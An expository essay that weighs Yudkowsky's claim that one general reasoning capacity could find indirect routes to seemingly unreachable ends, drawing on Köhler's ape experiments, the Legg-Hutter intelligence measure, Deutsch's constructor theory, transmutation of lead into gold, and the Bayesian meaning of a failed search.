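# Can a general reasoner find indirect routes to ends that seem out of reach? Assessing claims about how widely intelligence works

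## The argument and the idea of intelligence behind it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, published the short essay *The Power of Intelligence* in 2007. It is on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. Yudkowsky argues that a single human capacity, the ability to find ways of getting things done, produced achievements as different as vaccination, farming and the Moon landings, and that people badly underrate what that capacity could still do.

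In this argument, an end is a state of the world that someone wants to bring about, and a route is a chain of causes that leads to it from actions available now. Many useful routes are indirect, meaning that their early steps do not look like progress. For example, someone who wants a field of wheat may have to begin by digging for iron ore. A general reasoner is an agent, or an organised group of agents, that can look for routes to many unrelated kinds of end. The breadth of a capacity is the range of kinds of end it helps to reach, regardless of how well it does on each.

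### Animals without claws

Yudkowsky imagines an observer five million years ago, when predators had teeth and claws and their prey had shells, horns and venom. The observer considers what the "Squishy Things", human ancestors with no natural weapons, might one day do, and rules out one possibility after another. The observer reasons that they cannot cut stone, because that takes steel and they cannot excrete steel. They cannot melt metal because their bodies do not get nearly hot enough, and they cannot handle DNA because their fingers are far too large. The observer also thinks evolution would need at least another ten million years before they could fly across continents.

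Those remarks about bodies are all correct. The observer goes wrong by considering only what a body can do directly to achieve each end, and so never thinks of a furnace, which no animal has inside it but hands can build.

The essay then explains why people resist the idea that intelligence could do much more. Yudkowsky writes that most people can, with some effort, imagine a way to cure smallpox, build a computer or reach the Moon if they consider these one at a time, but they cannot imagine a single trick that would accomplish all of them. A promise of many unrelated successes, such as visiting Mars and curing ageing, therefore "just sounds wrong". He answers that "one trick cured smallpox and built airplanes and cultivated wheat and tamed fire". Nobody fully understands how the trick works, but that is a fact about people's current knowledge and not evidence against the trick.

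This psychological claim is plausible, though Yudkowsky offers no experiment to support it. People can also have a good reason to doubt a promise of many unrelated successes, since sellers of cure-all tonics make the same kind of promise and deserve distrust. Yudkowsky does give one apparent case in which a single source produced a long list of very different results. If that case holds up, the variety of the promised successes is not enough to refute a promise, though it is no reason to believe one either.

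### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky wrote an essay and left some of his steps unstated. In order, they run roughly as follows.

1. People have reached ends that would have looked out of reach to an observer who knew only their bodies and surroundings.
2. One capacity, finding causal routes to ends, did this.
3. That capacity does not depend on the end being of a particular kind.
4. The capacity can exist in greater strength than humans have it, and greater strength reaches more ends.

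Therefore a general reasoner stronger than people would reach many ends to which nobody now sees a route.

The essay supports these steps very unequally. Most of it covers the surprising human record. The claim about a single capacity rests mainly on the sentence about one trick, and the claim that it works on ends of any kind rests on Yudkowsky insisting that the model of intelligence is the whole human being and not the chess champion. Together, these two claims form a single-mechanism inference that the capacity will work on many new ends because one mechanism explains its past successes on different ones. The possibility of greater strength gets the least argument. Yudkowsky says near the close that anyone who understood the power deeply enough "could create and shape" it. He more or less assumes that a created version could exceed the human one and that the extra strength would bring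 results.

This line of reasoning can lead to two conclusions of very different strength. The weak one is that some routes exist which nobody now sees. It requires little more than the record of human discovery and the modest assumption that such discoveries have not just ended. The strong one is that a sufficiently intelligent reasoner would reach any end on a given list. This requires that every end on the list have a route, and that the reasoner be able to find it and have the time and materials to follow it. The conclusion of the numbered argument, which refers to "many ends", lies between the two, and accepting the weak conclusion does not commit a reader to either of the others.

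Yudkowsky's list of promised ends has seven entries. If a strong reasoner had an 80 per cent chance at each, and the chances were independent, it would achieve all seven about 21 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky's diagnosis implies that the chances are not independent, because the same process would be at work on every item, so a reasoner strong enough for one would probably be strong enough for the next. That is a fair point about finding routes, but it doesn't apply to whether the routes exist, because whether human cells permit a cure for ageing has no bearing on whether physics has a unified theory.

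### Fixed ends and changing routes

The idea of intelligence that Yudkowsky relies on is much older than his essay. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James distinguished mental from mechanical activity by comparing a lover with iron filings. Filings near a magnet fly towards it and stick. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against the card for ever and never pass round its edge. Romeo, with a wall between him and Juliet, soon climbs it or finds some other way to reach her. James wrote that with the lover "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be ...", whereas the filings follow a fixed path that leads to the magnet only by accident.

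He drew the same contrast between air bubbles and a frog. Bubbles that rise into an upside-down jar of water stay lodged under its bottom, while a frog there explores until it swims down and out under the rim. James's criterion for whether a mind is present was the pursuit of future ends with a choice of means.

The criterion is easy to meet. James reported experiments in which physiologists put acid on the right knee of a headless frog. The frog wiped the acid off with its right foot, and after that foot was amputated, it often used the left one. He cited such cases to show how the test is applied, without deciding whether a frog's spinal cord counts as intelligent. If a headless frog comes near to passing, then varying the means to a fixed end is common in nature, and the human record must be unusual because of how long and varied the indirect routes became.

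The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler studied detours in experiments he ran on Tenerife between 1913 and 1917. In *The Mentality of Apes*, Köhler (1925) observed that people start to call an animal's behaviour intelligent when circumstances block the obvious course and it takes a roundabout one, not when it goes straight to its objective by a route that comes naturally to it. So he blocked the direct way to a piece of food, left an indirect way open and watched what the animal did.

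Small changes in layout could determine whether an animal found an indirect route. When Köhler threw food well beyond a wire fence, a dog ran round to it at once in a wide curve. When he dropped the food just on the other side of the wire, the same dog stayed where she was, pushing her nose at the fence. A girl of fifteen months, who had been walking for only a few weeks, looked along a similar barrier, laughed and trotted round it. Hens rushed back and forth until some of them happened to reach a place where the way round was short.

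Köhler's chimpanzees went further, because they made tools to reach food. He gave one of them, Sultan, two hollow bamboo rods. Each was too short to reach the fruit outside the bars, but one fitted inside the other. For over an hour Sultan failed to get the fruit. He tried each rod in turn, dragged over a box that didn't help, and pushed one rod along with the other until it touched the fruit. Köhler put a finger into the open end of a rod right in front of him, but this had no effect, and Köhler stopped the trial. The keeper, who stayed behind, reported that Sultan sat playing with the rods, happened to hold them in a straight line, pushed the thinner one into the thicker and ran to the bars to pull in a banana. All this took barely five minutes. The next day Sultan spent a few seconds on his old method and then joined the rods. Later he joined three, and when Köhler plugged the opening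 of one with a block of wood, Sultan pulled the plug out before joining the rods.

The rods first lined up by chance, and only the keeper saw it happen. But chance does not explain why Sultan turned at once from playing to getting the fruit, or how he joined the rods on later days without such an accident. Other trials show the limits of what the animals could work out. A chimpanzee called Chica tried to drag a box full of stones and gave up without touching the stones. Another, Rana, held two small sticks end to end in her hand, so that they looked like one long pole, and tried to use them for jumping.

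The experiments also differ from the cases that matter to Yudkowsky's argument, because Köhler always left an indirect route open. Nobody has arranged such a route to an end like a cure for ageing, so a blocked direct route is not evidence that an indirect one exists.

### From a test to a measure

James and Köhler offer ways to recognise intelligence, but a claim about stronger reasoners also needs some notion of how much intelligence a reasoner has. Yudkowsky proposed one a year after his essay, in a post of 28 October 2008, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*. Optimization here means steering events into outcomes that the agent prefers and that would rarely happen otherwise. One can measure it by the fraction of possible outcomes that the agent would have liked at least as much as the one it got. A fraction of one in 1,024 corresponds to ten bits, because halving ten times gives one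 in 1,024.

"Cross-domain" adds breadth. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, and neither can do the other's work, but a person can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure inside. "Efficient" means that Yudkowsky measures intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources the system needed, or by the amount of earlier optimization that went into making it. Natural selection rates very low by this measure, even though it designed both the bee and the beaver, because it finds designs by testing enormous numbers of living organisms.

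The division is the definition's weak point because time, energy and materials have no common unit, and two agents can change places in the ranking when one resource becomes cheaper. The definition makes clear that achieving more kinds of end with fewer resources counts as more intelligent, but it doesn't settle how to measure the amount. In a follow-up, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky complained that the definitions in dictionaries and psychology were "mere black boxes containing human parts", and contrasted them with several from AI researchers. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum had defined intelligence as the power to quickly find an adequate solution in a search space that looks immense beforehand. That is close to the essay's picture of a mind looking for paths through a web of causes.

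Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went furthest towards a formula. They combined the common features of many expert definitions into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then expressed each part mathematically. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The rule for assigning rewards determines the agent's ends. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent earns a dollar for correctly guessing the number of heads. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent notices and changes its guess.

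The measure adds up an agent's success over all environments of this sort:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum running over every environment μ in the set E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Υ(π) | The universal intelligence of the agent π |
| π | The agent: a rule that takes the history so far and gives the probability of each possible next action |
| μ | An environment: a rule that takes the history so far and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward |
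| E | The set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent π can expect to collect in the environment μ |
| K(μ) | The complexity of μ: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of μ in the sum, which halves with every extra bit of complexity |

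The weights are a numerical form of Occam's razor, the rule that simpler hypotheses deserve more belief. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about 1 in a million, so success in the simpler one counts roughly a thousand times as much. The formula also separates intelligence from skill in one field. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, gets a high reward in the chess environment, which has a small weight because chess is complex, and very little reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter point out that a crude program that only kept a table of which actions had led to reward after which observations would outscore Deep Blue, because it would pick up some regularity in almost any environment.

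Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can compute K in general. For the same reason, nobody can build the agent with the highest possible score, which Legg and Hutter call AIXI. The scores also depend on the choice of reference computer. Legg and Hutter show that changing the computer alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small for any reasonable choice. But even 20 bits can alter a weight by a factor of a million, so two people who picked different computers could rank the same two agents in opposite orders.

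Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, raise this difficulty for any single scale of intelligence. They agree that general intelligence is success at many goals in many environments, but deny that it is one unified capacity or that anyone can combine all the goals and environments into one number without weighting them arbitrarily. If they are right, the claim that the capacity can exist "in greater strength" has no single meaning.

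The claim can survive in a weaker form. A reasoner that does at least as well as people on every relevant end, and better on some, is stronger however one weights those ends. But Yudkowsky can then no longer infer that a system that excels at some tasks is ahead on the rest. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems in particular to combine superhuman ability in some areas with surprising failures in others.

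### Intelligence, knowledge and power

In ordinary speech "intelligence" often suggests book learning, and Yudkowsky blames that association for much of the scepticism he meets. The word calls to mind a chess grandmaster who can't get a date, or a professor who couldn't survive outside a university. People then object that professional success takes more than intelligence, which Yudkowsky says is "as if charisma resided in the kidneys". In his sense of the word, winning someone over uses intelligence like any other task, since it means finding a route to an end through another person's behaviour.

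Yudkowsky and Nate Soares kept to this usage in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they divide the work of intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering towards a chosen outcome. They compare the word "intelligence" with "engine". A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have very little in common inside, but people group them together because of what they do. This comparison is hard to reconcile with "one trick". If many mechanisms can do the work of intelligence, the fact that intelligence produced both vaccines and aircraft does not show that one mechanism produced both.

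Knowledge is different from intelligence, as another of Köhler's trials with Sultan shows. Köhler took him into a room, threw a banana out of a high window and closed the shutter. By the time Köhler had turned round, Sultan was on his way out through the door, down the corridor and round to the ground below the window. He could see almost none of this route from the room, but he knew the building. An equally clever chimpanzee who had never been in the corridor would not have known enough to plan the route. A reasoner draws the steps of a route from knowledge, and uses intelligence to join them or look for missing ones. A list of human achievements does not show how much is due to knowledge and how much to intelligence.

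Intelligence also doesn't guarantee success, because the intelligent choice is the one most likely to succeed given what the agent knows. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Players who answer yes get the note. After a dozen rounds, any sensible player has settled on yes. The player does not know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note. A less intelligent player who had not noticed the pattern might say no and live.

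Finally, power depends on means as well as reasoning. Yudkowsky answers the saying that intelligence is no match for a gun by pointing out that guns did not grow on trees. Intelligence did produce guns, but over centuries, which gave people time to find ways to make metal and gunpowder. That does not help an unarmed person facing a gun now. An estimate of what a strong reasoner could achieve must therefore account for the time and materials it would have.

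*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book in *Reason* magazine, objects that they blur the line between prediction and steering by defining intelligence as both together. The review gives the example of an economist, who can understand markets without directing them. On this view, the definition makes every intelligent system an agent that shapes the world, without evidence from any real system.

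### What the definition leaves open

Breadth raises the same problem. If "intelligence" means success in many settings, then a highly intelligent reasoner would succeed in many settings by definition, which is no evidence that such a reasoner exists or could exist. The Legg-Hutter formula gives a high score to any agent that does well across many environments, but we need observation to find out whether any agent does.

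James described a version of this trap in the psychology of his day. Some writers explained memory by crediting the soul with a faculty of memory, which amounted to saying that people remember because they have the power to remember. James asked why that power should retain yesterday's events better than last year's, weaken with illness and improve with repetition. He concluded that the faculty depends on conditions, and that the interesting task is to find them. Saying that people reached the Moon because they are intelligent explains equally little, unless someone can add when intelligence works, when it fails and what strengthens it.

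The breadth of human intelligence is thus a question of fact, and researchers disagree about it. The Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yann LeCun holds that people only seem general. He called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, asks whether humans are truly general and recommends that AI research aim at specialised, superhuman performance. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, replies that such critics confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains are extremely general. In The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues answer that the brain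 covers only "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems and that people feel general because they cannot perceive their blind spots. Legg and Hutter suspected that humans might not score very high on their measure of intelligence, since so much of the brain serves the particular senses that people have.

The fraction probably doesn't matter to Yudkowsky's argument. Any finite mind can solve almost none of the problems that mathematics allows, but the argument requires only breadth over the ends that people might want, in a world that follows regular laws. The remark about blind spots is a stronger objection. Yudkowsky's examples of fire, wheat, vaccines and aircraft are all successes, chosen for that reason. They leave out the ends that people sought and never reached, and those that nobody thought of seeking, so they cannot show how wide the human range is.

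## When an end is out of reach, and what failing to see a route shows

A list of ends that people have sought but never reached would mix very different cases, because "out of reach" can mean at least four things.

| Sense | What stands in the way | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Logic or a law of nature rules the end out | Nothing, unless the supposed law is wrong |
| Unreachable from here | The laws allow the end, but no route leads to it from present resources in the time allowed | More time or better resources |
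| Undiscovered | A route exists, but nobody knows it | Finding the route |
| Unaffordable | Somebody knows a route, but it is too slow or costly to follow | Cheaper steps, or someone willing to pay |

More intelligence would help most with undiscovered ends. It might also help find a route that needs fewer resources when the known ones need too many, but it can't help with a forbidden end. Someone who has looked for a route and found none often can't tell whether the end is forbidden, unreachable or undiscovered.

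### Perpetual motion and the squared circle

A perpetual motion machine would do work forever without a supply of energy. In *Constructor Theory* (2012), the physicist David Deutsch compares two true explanations of why such a machine won't run. One is that a particular axle turns the wheel too weakly, and the other is that the machine would violate the conservation of energy. An inventor who understood only the problem with the axle might waste a lot of time modifying the machine. The conservation law rules out every design, including those nobody has drawn yet, so being cleverer would not help an inventor build one.

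Squaring the circle, as the Greeks posed the problem, is logically impossible. The task is to draw a square with the same area as a given circle, in a finite number of steps, using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. For a circle of radius 1, the side of the square must be √π. Starting from a length of 1, a compass and straightedge can produce only lengths obtained from whole numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking square roots. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π is not a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, which means √π cannot be obtained this way.

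Squaring the circle is easy with other tools. If a wheel's thickness is half its radius, inking its rim and rolling it through one full turn leaves a rectangular track with the same area as the wheel's face, and a compass and straightedge can turn that rectangle into a square. The proof therefore shows only that the task is impossible under a restriction on the means. Anyone who calls an end impossible should check whether they have assumed a similar restriction without noticing.

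The French Academy of Sciences announced in 1775 that it would stop examining perpetual motion machines and attempts to square the circle. Lindemann's proof that the circle cannot be squared came more than a century later, and physicists did not establish the general conservation of energy until the 1840s. But the Academy had long experience of failed submissions, and it was right about both problems.

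### Lead into gold

Turning lead into gold has been out of reach in all four senses at one time or another. The number of protons in an atom's nucleus determines which element it is, and lead has 82 while gold has 79. Chemical reactions rearrange the electrons around nuclei but don't change the number of protons. Making gold from lead by chemical means, as the alchemists tried to do, was therefore a forbidden end.

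Natural law does allow the change by other means, but those means were out of a medieval alchemist's reach because they depended on several centuries of further physics and engineering. By the early 1900s, physicists had learned that radioactive atoms turn into other elements, and the end was closer to being one whose route simply hadn't been discovered yet.

Physicists can now turn lead into gold, but making a useful amount would be unaffordable. CERN's *ALICE detects the conversion of lead into gold at the LHC* describes how this happens in the Large Hadron Collider. When lead nuclei narrowly miss each other, their electromagnetic fields can knock protons out of a nucleus, and a lead nucleus that loses three becomes gold. According to Hungary's Wigner Research Centre for Physics, the collider produced about 86 billion gold nuclei this way between 2015 and 2018. Together they weighed 29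 picograms, and they lasted a fraction of a second before hitting the equipment and breaking up. At that rate, making a single gram would take well over 100 billion years, roughly ten times the age of the universe.

Mercury is a better starting point because it has only one more proton than gold. Rutkowski, Harter and Parisi (2025), in *Scalable Chrysopoeia via (n, 2n) Reactions Driven by Deuterium-Tritium Fusion Neutrons*, simulated a fusion power plant with mercury in the layer around its core. A fast neutron from the fusion reaction knocks a neutron out of a mercury-198 nucleus, leaving mercury-197, which decays within days into stable gold. They calculated a yield of about two tonnes of gold a year for each gigawatt of heat.

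Their company, the San Francisco start-up Marathon Fusion, announced in October 2026 that it had turned mercury into gold the month before, at ten times CERN's record. It gave no yield and did not define the comparison, EconoTimes reported in *Marathon Fusion Claims Mercury-to-Gold Test, but Gives No Yield* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *利用核聚变技术，美初创公司Marathon Fusion宣称实现“水银变黄金* (2026), puts the present reactor's fusion power at about one kilowatt, a millionth of the simulated plant's. Fresh gold would contain radioactive isotopes and, according to the company's model, would need to be stored for 7 to 18 years before anyone could sell it.

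An end can also become more or less affordable without any discovery. Rutkowski and colleagues estimated that gold would double a fusion plant's revenue. Less than a year later, *Self-subsidizing Mercury Remediation with Fusion Reactors* (2026) estimated that it would triple revenue at the gold prices of the time.

### Comte and the composition of the stars

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte argued in *Cours de philosophie positive* that astronomers could determine the shapes, distances, sizes and movements of the heavenly bodies, but could never by any means study their chemical composition. He reasoned that sight is the only human sense that reaches the stars, so any inquiry that could not be reduced to visual observation was impossible. He added that a blind species could have no astronomy at all, however intelligent it was.

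Comte wrote that anyone who tried to fix such limits in detail would almost inevitably place them too near or too far. People with no mathematics cannot believe that anyone could measure the distance to a body nobody can visit. Others know enough to accept that measurement but deny that anyone could weigh the Sun. He therefore proposed a rule for questions about the stars. If a question clearly comes down to visual observation, people will eventually answer it. If it clearly needs some other kind of contact, they never will. If neither is clear, one should suspend judgment, which he called a rare and very necessary habit of mind. The rule had at least one success. He expected astronomers to measure the distances of some stars before long, and Friedrich Bessel published the first reliable measurement in 1838.

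Comte classed the chemical composition of stars as clearly unknowable, when by his own rule he should have suspended judgment. He was right that all the evidence would have to arrive as light, but he underestimated how much information light carries. A prism spreads starlight into a band of colours crossed by dark lines. Each element, when heated in a laboratory flame, gives off light at its own positions in the band, and it absorbs light at the same positions. Matching the dark lines in starlight to the bright lines in the laboratory therefore identifies elements in the star.

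The first clues were already in print, as Hearnshaw (2010) recounts in *Auguste Comte's Blunder*. Joseph Fraunhofer studied the lines in sunlight in 1814, and by 1823 he had shown that the spectra of Sirius and Betelgeuse differ. In 1859, two years after Comte's death, Gustav Kirchhoff deduced that the Sun contains sodium, and he soon added iron, calcium, magnesium, nickel and chromium. By 1864 William Huggins and William Miller had described the spectra of about 50 stars. They reported nine elements in the star Aldebaran, four of them wrongly. The new technique caused excitement partly because it seemed to do what Comte had expressly ruled out, according to *Spectroscopy—So What?*, which quotes the astronomer Norman Lockyer's 1873 boast that "we can take the very Sun itself to pieces".

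Finding out how much of each element a star contains took far longer. It required better instruments, years of laboratory measurement, and a theory of how atoms lose electrons at high temperatures, which Meghnad Saha supplied in 1920. In 1925 Cecilia Payne estimated the relative amounts of 18 elements and found that hydrogen and helium were by far the most common, a result she doubted. Hearnshaw dates reliable quantitative analysis to about a century after Comte's claim. For an astronomer in 1835, then, there was an undiscovered route to identifying the elements in a star, but measuring their amounts was probably unreachable within a lifetime.

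In his remark about the blind species, Comte makes the same mistake as Yudkowsky's imaginary observer, because an intelligent blind species could build a device that turns light into sound.

### Forbidden, or achievable with the right knowledge

Comte had no law of nature to support his "never". Deutsch holds that a valid argument that a task is impossible must ultimately rest on one. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that every physical transformation anyone might propose is either impossible because the laws of nature forbid it, or "achievable, given the right knowledge".

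He argues for it by contradiction. If the laws of nature permitted a transformation that no knowledge could ever bring about, some obstacle would have to defeat every attempt, whatever anyone learned. But a true statement that nothing could ever overcome this obstacle would itself express a law of nature, so the laws would forbid the transformation after all. A shortage of knowledge or wealth isn't an obstacle of this kind, because people might overcome it.

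Here, a task is "possible" if the laws of physics set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it and how well that thing could keep its ability to do so again. This is stricter than saying that the laws permit an event, a distinction central to *Constructor Theory of Thermodynamics* (2016). The laws permit random thermal motion to assemble the parts of a car, but a car is overwhelmingly unlikely to appear without a factory or something like one.

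Deutsch's claim may look like a tautology, since anyone who knows how to solve a problem can solve it. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* answers that the claim is about barriers. Deutsch denies that any end is allowed by the laws of physics yet permanently out of reach, as Comte's claim about the stars required. If Deutsch is right, "nobody will ever do this" needs a law to support it. So does a confident "somebody could", because a designer without a working design must also appeal to some general principle. Deutsch notes that disputes over controlled fusion, immortality and molecule-building machines have relied on the participants' intuitions instead.

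The dichotomy is much less help to anyone who wants a particular end by a particular date. Deutsch's wording in the book does cover transformations "in a given time with given resources", so one can ask whether the laws of physics permit making a kilogram of gold from mercury in a year with one power plant. But that year covers only the transformation. In *Constructor Theory* he says that performing a task does not include building the machine that performs it or obtaining what the machine requires. A process that takes one second counts as achievable in one second even if people need three centuries to invent it.

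He calls the version of a task that includes all these preliminaries "pharaonic", after the pharaoh who made the Israelites find their own brick-making materials. He concedes that whether a pharaonic task is possible depends partly on local conditions, because natural resources differ from place to place. An actual reasoner always faces the pharaonic version. The dichotomy therefore doesn't rule out ends that are unreachable from here, even though no law of nature forbids the final step.

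The right knowledge may also be out of reach. Suppose a locked file opens with a key of only 128 binary digits. Anyone who has the key can open the file at once, but someone guessing a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues more generally that how efficiently something can be computed matters to philosophy as well as to engineering. Some knowledge may also exceed what human brains can grasp. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane expected the universe to be "queerer than we can suppose", and Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* predicts that further progress in science will bring deeper bafflement. Deutsch disagrees because he thinks people can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain.

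Even if he is right about that, the dichotomy implies only that for each permitted transformation there is some knowledge that would bring it about. A given person, laboratory or machine may never acquire that knowledge, or may acquire it too late to use.

The dichotomy also doesn't tell us which class a disputed end belongs to. Howard Barnum (2012), in a review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, calls Deutsch's conclusions "often sweeping" and points out that Deutsch is also a fallibilist, someone who holds that even our best theories may be false. Barnum uses this point against Deutsch's confidence about quantum theory, but it also applies to the dichotomy. If the known laws may be wrong or incomplete, we may not know whether a cure for ageing is forbidden or achievable, even if we are sure it must be one or the other.

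### Expecting success without seeing the route

A person can sometimes reasonably expect someone else to reach an end without seeing how they will do it. In a 2008 post, *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines watching the chess champion Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster, Mr G. Yudkowsky plays too poorly to tell their styles apart, so he would guess the same next move for either player, the one that looks best to him. Yet he confidently expects Kasparov to win. Believing that Kasparov is the better player means expecting that the game will probably end in a position where he has won, so a loss would count against the belief.

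In his other example, a friend drives him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns, and he would be just as confident if they had set out from a different house. To make this prediction, he must believe that the friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the city and plans well enough to get there.

A participant in the discussion *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* objected that coins behave the same way. Nobody can predict each toss, but about half of many tosses will come up heads, even though coins are not intelligent. The similarity ends when something interferes. If roadworks close the usual road, the friend takes another and still arrives, but if someone turns twenty of the coins from heads to tails, later tosses don't make up the difference. William James drew the same contrast between Romeo and the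 iron filings. A thermostat, however, does compensate, holding a room at 20 degrees through weather that nobody foresaw. So a predictable result from unpredictable steps shows at most that something is correcting for disturbances, which a simple device can do.

Kasparov's record at chess justifies the confidence in him. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a success rate from past trials, gives a rough idea of how much confidence a record justifies. If we assume at the outset that every success rate is equally likely, the chance of another success after n successes in n trials is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After twenty straight wins, that is about 95 per cent. With no trials, it is 50 per cent, which reflects only the starting assumption.

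The rule relies on the next trial resembling the earlier ones, which becomes less likely as the end becomes less familiar. Kasparov's wins are strong evidence of how he would do in his next chess game, weaker evidence of how he would do at another board game, and very little evidence of whether he could find his way to an airport. How well a record predicts success at a new task depends on whether both tasks use the same ability.

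The chess example also assumes that a win is possible. An ordinary game begins with the sides nearly level, and thousands of earlier games show that strong players beat weaker ones from there. But even Kasparov could not win with a bare king against a king and queen, because a bare king cannot checkmate. Nobody knows whether the search for a cure for ageing starts from a position like the level game or the bare king.

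### What a failed search shows

In the essay on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky writes that "a blank map does not correspond to a blank territory". That is true, and being puzzled about how to reach an end doesn't prove that no route exists. But a map can be blank because nobody has explored the area or because surveyors explored it and found nothing. A failure to find a route is evidence that there isn't one, and that evidence is stronger the more likely the search was to find a route if one existed.

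Suppose that 500 of 1,000 ends have a route, a starting probability of 50 per cent, and that experts who search find an existing route 30 per cent of the time. They find 150 routes and miss 350. They also find nothing for the 500 ends that have no route, so they fail on 850 ends. Of those, 350 have a route, or about 41 per cent. If the experts find an existing route 95 per cent of the time, they miss only 25, and the share falls to 25/525, or about 5 per cent.

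In general, let p be the probability that a route exists before anyone looks, and d the probability that the search would find an existing route. After the search fails, the probability that a route exists is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

| Starting probability | After a failed search with a 30% chance of finding an existing route | After a failed search with a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 0.6% |
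| 50% | 41% | 5% |
| 90% | 86% | 31% |

Somebody who thinks about a hard problem for an afternoon might have a 1 per cent chance of finding a route that exists. If the probability that a route exists was 50 per cent beforehand, their failure lowers it to 49.7 per cent. Yudkowsky is therefore right to dismiss the reaction of someone who merely can't picture how a thing would be done. But failing to see a route never raises the probability that one exists, so it is no reason to expect one. The starting probability has to come from somewhere else, such as what the laws of nature permit and how attempts at similar ends have turned out.

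Adding more searchers makes a failure to find a route stronger evidence that none exists only if they look in different places. If the chance that a route exists starts at 50 per cent, and each search has a 30 per cent chance of finding an existing route, two independent failures lower the chance that one exists to 33 per cent, and ten lower it to below 3 per cent. If ten teams share the same training and try the same methods, their failures together may be little more evidence than one team's failure.

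The alchemists' attempt to turn lead into gold is an example. Suppose someone in 1700 had given a 25 per cent chance to a chemical route, 25 per cent to a route of some unknown kind, and 50 per cent to there being none. Centuries of work with furnaces and acids might well have had a 95 per cent chance of finding a chemical route if there was one, and almost no chance of finding any other. Their failure would cut the probability of a chemical route to under 2 per cent. The probability of an unknown kind of route would rise to about 33 per cent, because it takes a share of what the chemical route lost and the alchemists had searched thoroughly only where they knew how to search.

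Hearnshaw concludes that Comte had evidently not read Fraunhofer, so Comte's failure to think of a way to analyse starlight should hardly have changed the estimate of whether one existed. The French academicians had better evidence in 1775 that the circle could not be squared, because many people had tried many different approaches.

A stronger reasoner can find only the routes that exist, so these figures also limit how often we should expect it to succeed. Suppose it would find four in five of the routes that the experts missed. If the experts' search was weak, so that the chance of a route is 41 per cent, the reasoner's chance of success is about 33 per cent, compared with under 4 per cent if their search was thorough. Four in five is probably generous after a thorough search, because the routes it misses tend to be the hard ones.

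## How a reasoner finds a long indirect route

Even when a route to an end exists, a reasoner has to pick it out from everything else it could do, and the number of alternatives grows very fast with the length of the route. Computer scientists call this task search. In search, a state is one way the world could be, and each action turns one state into another.

Suppose the route has twelve steps, with ten possible actions at each. That makes a trillion possible sequences. If only one of them works and the reasoner has no way to tell which in advance, it could need more than eleven days to find it, even testing a million sequences a second. For a route of eighteen steps, it could need over 30,000 years.

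Searching from both ends takes far less computation. The reasoner works six steps forward from the present state, which takes a million sequences, and six steps back from the end, which takes another million if each state has ten possible predecessors. It then looks for a state that both searches reached. This takes about 2 × 10^6 sequences, or two seconds. But the reasoner has to remember a million states and know the final state in enough detail to work back from it. Newell and Simon (1976), two founders of artificial intelligence research, pointed out that recognising success can be much easier than producing it. Any chess player can recognise checkmate, but Newell and Simon knew of no person or program that could simply generate a winning strategy.

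A subgoal is an intermediate state that the reasoner aims at because the end is easier to reach from it. If the reasoner knows which states the route passes through after the third, sixth and ninth steps, it needs only four three-step searches of 1,000 sequences each, or 4,000 sequences in all. A route twice as long, with seven subgoals, would require searching 8,000 sequences, compared with 10^24 for blind search.

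The spacing of the subgoals matters a great deal. If the three came after the first, second and third steps, the last nine steps would still leave a billion sequences to search. In *Planning as Search* (1987), the computer scientist Richard Korf therefore treated the distance between subgoals as a basic measure of how hard a problem is.

### Means-ends analysis

In 1957 Newell and Simon, with the programmer J. C. Shaw, created a program that worked out subgoals for itself. They named it the General Problem Solver, or GPS, and its first account was Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958). They took many of its mechanisms from transcripts of people thinking aloud as they solved problems. Its central method, means-ends analysis, works like this:

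1. Compare the present state with the end and pick out a difference.
2. Choose an action that reduces that difference.
3. If the action isn't possible yet, make its missing preconditions the next subgoal and apply the same method to them.
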